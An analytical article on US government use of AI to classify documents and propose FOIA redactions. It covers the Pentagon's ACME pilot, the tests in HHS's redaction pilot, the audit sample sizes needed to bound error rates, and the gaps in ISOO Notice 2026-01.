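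If an agency checks 2,995 documents and finds no mistakes, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. To say the same after finding one mistake, it needs a total sample of about 4,740 with no others, and it should decide on the larger sample in advance. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of failing the smaller audit by making at least one mistake.

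The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every mistake. If they notice only half, they need to read about 6,000 documents. If they notice a third, like the unaided participants in the experiment, they need about 9,000. An agency could estimate the share its auditors notice by slipping documents with known secrets into the sample. The auditors should not see the model's labels, and the sample should include some documents that the model flagged or referred, because otherwise the auditors could infer the labels.

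An overall error limit can also hide a high error rate on one subject. To show an error rate below 0.1% on each of ten subjects, an agency would need to check about 30,000 documents. It might reasonably accept a looser limit for trade reports and have people read everything on human sources. The agency should do the audit before release, while it can still hold back the batch and look for similar mistakes.

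Besides checking documents that a model releases, an agency needs people to judge a random sample of those it withholds, without seeing the model's suggestions, to find out how much harmless material the agency is restricting. McDonald and colleagues suggested watching for skewed predictions, since a classifier could learn to link an ethnic group with terrorism and withhold a disproportionate share of documents about that group.

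### The Pentagon's pilot

On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated classification within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The trial will use the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which Feinberg's memo describes as a suite of AI-aided tools. If the trial succeeds, ACME will eventually become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions.

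That phrase could mean that ACME is a searchable record of decisions officials have made, like the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's single guide but for the entire department, or that ACME makes the decisions itself. DefenseScoop leaned towards the second reading, noting that specially designated human officials have historically been responsible for these decisions. They still are under the executive order, so an official would have to adopt any decision that ACME proposed. An official who approves hundreds of proposals a day could meet this requirement without exercising much judgement.

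Feinberg argues that the system is needed because outdated procedures produce wrong labels, trap data in separate networks and delay the release of information, which erodes public trust. In a notice to industry in August, the Air Force complained of high error rates and frequent overclassification, and said it had about 140 million pages of paper records waiting. According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the notice also linked ACME to the Pentagon's plan for sharing data between all the armed services during operations, and stated that manual classification prevents the department from sharing data fast enough.

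A shared reference could plausibly make labels more consistent, since agencies' guides have often contradicted each other. It could also spread a mistake. If one analyst misreads a guide, a few documents get the wrong label, but a wrong entry in a reference for the entire department would affect every document on that subject. (The mistake would then be easier to correct, at least for documents that the department had not yet released.)

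Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could help with misclassification, and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for an error to matter much. But he warned that AI could make mistakes faster, and that information released sooner to allies might leak through their weaker computer security. He also worried about the compilation effect, because a faster system would give adversaries more individually harmless pieces to combine.

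Wallin also questioned the pilot's short length. One problem is that a small trial would include few of the rarest sensitive documents. If one document in 500 would expose a human source, a trial on 1,000 documents would include about two. The department could learn more from a small trial by adding declassified documents about sources and having analysts label the same files independently. It needs the analysts' error rate to know whether ACME is an improvement.

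It is unclear how much of ACME already works. DefenseScoop described it as recently developed, but on 28 August the Air Force was still asking companies for the capability and gave them a week to reply. On 24 November, Federal News Network ran the headline *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use. It appears to have published no error rates for ACME, confidence thresholds, rules for when to abstain or plans for audits.

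### AI and public records

Several agencies are also adopting AI to propose redactions, the passages they black out before releasing a record under the Freedom of Information Act. Yildirim, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation from September 2026, reported that Customs and Border Protection was acquiring a tool from Google, while the Interior Department was using tools from Microsoft and the Justice Department tools from Veritone. Employees still review the recommendations. None of these agencies appears to have published error rates, thresholds, rules for when the tools should abstain, or audits for this work.

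The agencies' main argument is speed, and they do need to work faster. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that people submitted a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier, and that the backlog was the largest ever. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even a simple request. A faster tool could make more information useful even if it blacked out slightly too much, because a reporter who needs a record this month gains little from a perfectly redacted copy months later.

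David Cuillier, an expert on the act at the University of Florida, told the *Post* that AI could instead give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". A model could over-redact millions of pages, and each requester would have to challenge the result without seeing the redacted text. Redacting too little is also a risk. Yildirim pointed to the government's release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which contained needless redactions but also revealed information that identified victims.

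Adam Marshall, who wrote the Knight Institute's article and has litigated records requests for more than a decade, proposed ranking each use of AI by the probability and severity of harm. Acknowledging a request or removing duplicate documents would be low risk, and decisions at the core of the act would be high risk. Agencies would also test whether a tool helps them disclose as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. Unlike a test for missed names, this test would count needless redactions as failures.

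No government-wide rule requires such a test. In 2024 an advisory subcommittee asked the Justice Department to issue guidance on AI in records requests, but the department had not done so by the end of September 2026. The White House budget office requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, but its list of uses presumed to be high-impact does not include processing records requests. Marshall called the omission a mistake.

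### What the Health Department has tested

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published more about its tests than most agencies. Its *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes a tool that proposes redactions and gives a reason for each. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

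In one test it processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, about 11 per page. In another it processed 44,811 pages in just over 19 hours. HHS reported that the records submitted for its review had met "the highest accuracy standard (<5% error rate)".

HHS did not say what the 5% is a percentage of. Applied to the first test, 5% could allow up to about 55 faulty documents, 650 faulty pages or 7,400 wrong redactions. HHS also gave no sample size and did not separate missed information from needless redactions. A tool that left a passport number visible in one of every 25 documents would have the same 4% error rate by document as a tool that blacked out a harmless date in one of every 25.

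HHS also reported that, in the pages people checked from the first test, the tool had not left "a single name, personal address, or identifying number" unredacted. This is encouraging evidence about recall, but its strength depends on how many pages they checked. If they checked 300 and found nothing, up to about 1% of all the pages, or about 130, could still contain a missed identifier. The result also does not measure precision, since a program that blacked out every page would have passed. If the tool removed every name, it probably removed some that the public was entitled to see, such as those of officials acting in their public roles.

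The mention of checked pages is also hard to reconcile with the statement that human analysts review and approve all of the tool's suggestions. People may have checked only part of this test because HHS didn't intend to release the pages. But reviewing all 148,813 redactions at five seconds each would take about 207 hours, not including time to look for information the tool had missed. The second test ran at about 2,300 pages an hour, and HHS would need 39 analysts, each reading a page a minute, to keep up with that.

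This is a problem for any agency that promises both full human review and enormous savings. With the flawed classifier in McDonald's experiment, people who were meant to read every document took about 42% less time per word. That would be a welcome saving, but far smaller than you might expect from the tool's speed. The agency could save much more only if people stopped reading some pages, and it would then need random audits.

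HHS seems to have the means to measure its redaction tool's errors. In the Anata Web Redaction Suite, a language model recommends redactions and legal reviewers edit and finalise them, according to a privacy assessment (HHS, 2026). The suite logs the recommendations and the reviewers' changes, and HHS plans to use personal information in the records to test accuracy. Comparing the recommended and final redactions would show how often reviewers overrule the tool for each exemption. This comparison would miss errors that reviewers accepted, so HHS would also need people to redact a random sample without seeing the recommendations.

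HHS's Medicare and Medicaid agency is building another pilot, which covers only the exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy. In its 2026 report on records requests, HHS promised that qualified staff would test and review all AI outputs, but it gave no error figures for either pilot. HHS has published no confidence thresholds or rules for when the AI should abstain, and apparently no independent audit.

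The officials' case also includes releasing more records without waiting for requests. On 24 November HHS (2026) opened a website with tens of thousands of searchable records, and it expects the AI tool to help with such releases. If this continues, the public could see much more material, but the number of released pages would be a poor measure of success on its own because a released page can still be almost entirely redacted.

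### What ISOO's notice covers

ISOO Notice 2026-01, issued in March, applies to classified information, such as Pentagon secrets, and to controlled unclassified information, such as personal details in health records. Staff may not enter either kind into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any other environment without the required protection.

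By implication, agencies may use AI on suitably protected systems if they follow the existing rules. ISOO advised them to update their policies and to involve their technology, security and classification staff in deciding which systems qualify. It neither forbade nor explicitly permitted the use of models to suggest or assign labels.

The notice therefore covers whether information is safe inside the machine, but not whether the machine's labels are correct. ACME could meet every condition and still label a report from a human source Unclassified. The notice sets no maximum error rate and no threshold for referring a document to a person. It does not require agencies to test a model against human reviewers, keep a human in the process, audit a random sample or publish the results.

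ISOO distinguished "closed" systems, which stay fixed after deployment and give consistent output for identical inputs, from "open" ones, which may change as they take in new information. Many language models fit neither description neatly, because a model that nobody has updated can still give different answers to the same question. This matters for the officials' claim of consistency, which the Pentagon could easily check by having ACME label the same documents several times. However, a system that repeated the same mistake every time would pass.

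Outsiders may find it hard to learn how well these tools perform. *Study*, a post by the Brechner Freedom of Information Project, summarises a law journal article in which Ronald Capaldi called for audits of the algorithms agencies use on records requests and for public explanations of how agencies use them. He also argued for clarifying the act's trade secrets exemption so that agencies can't use it to withhold details of procedures their contractors developed.
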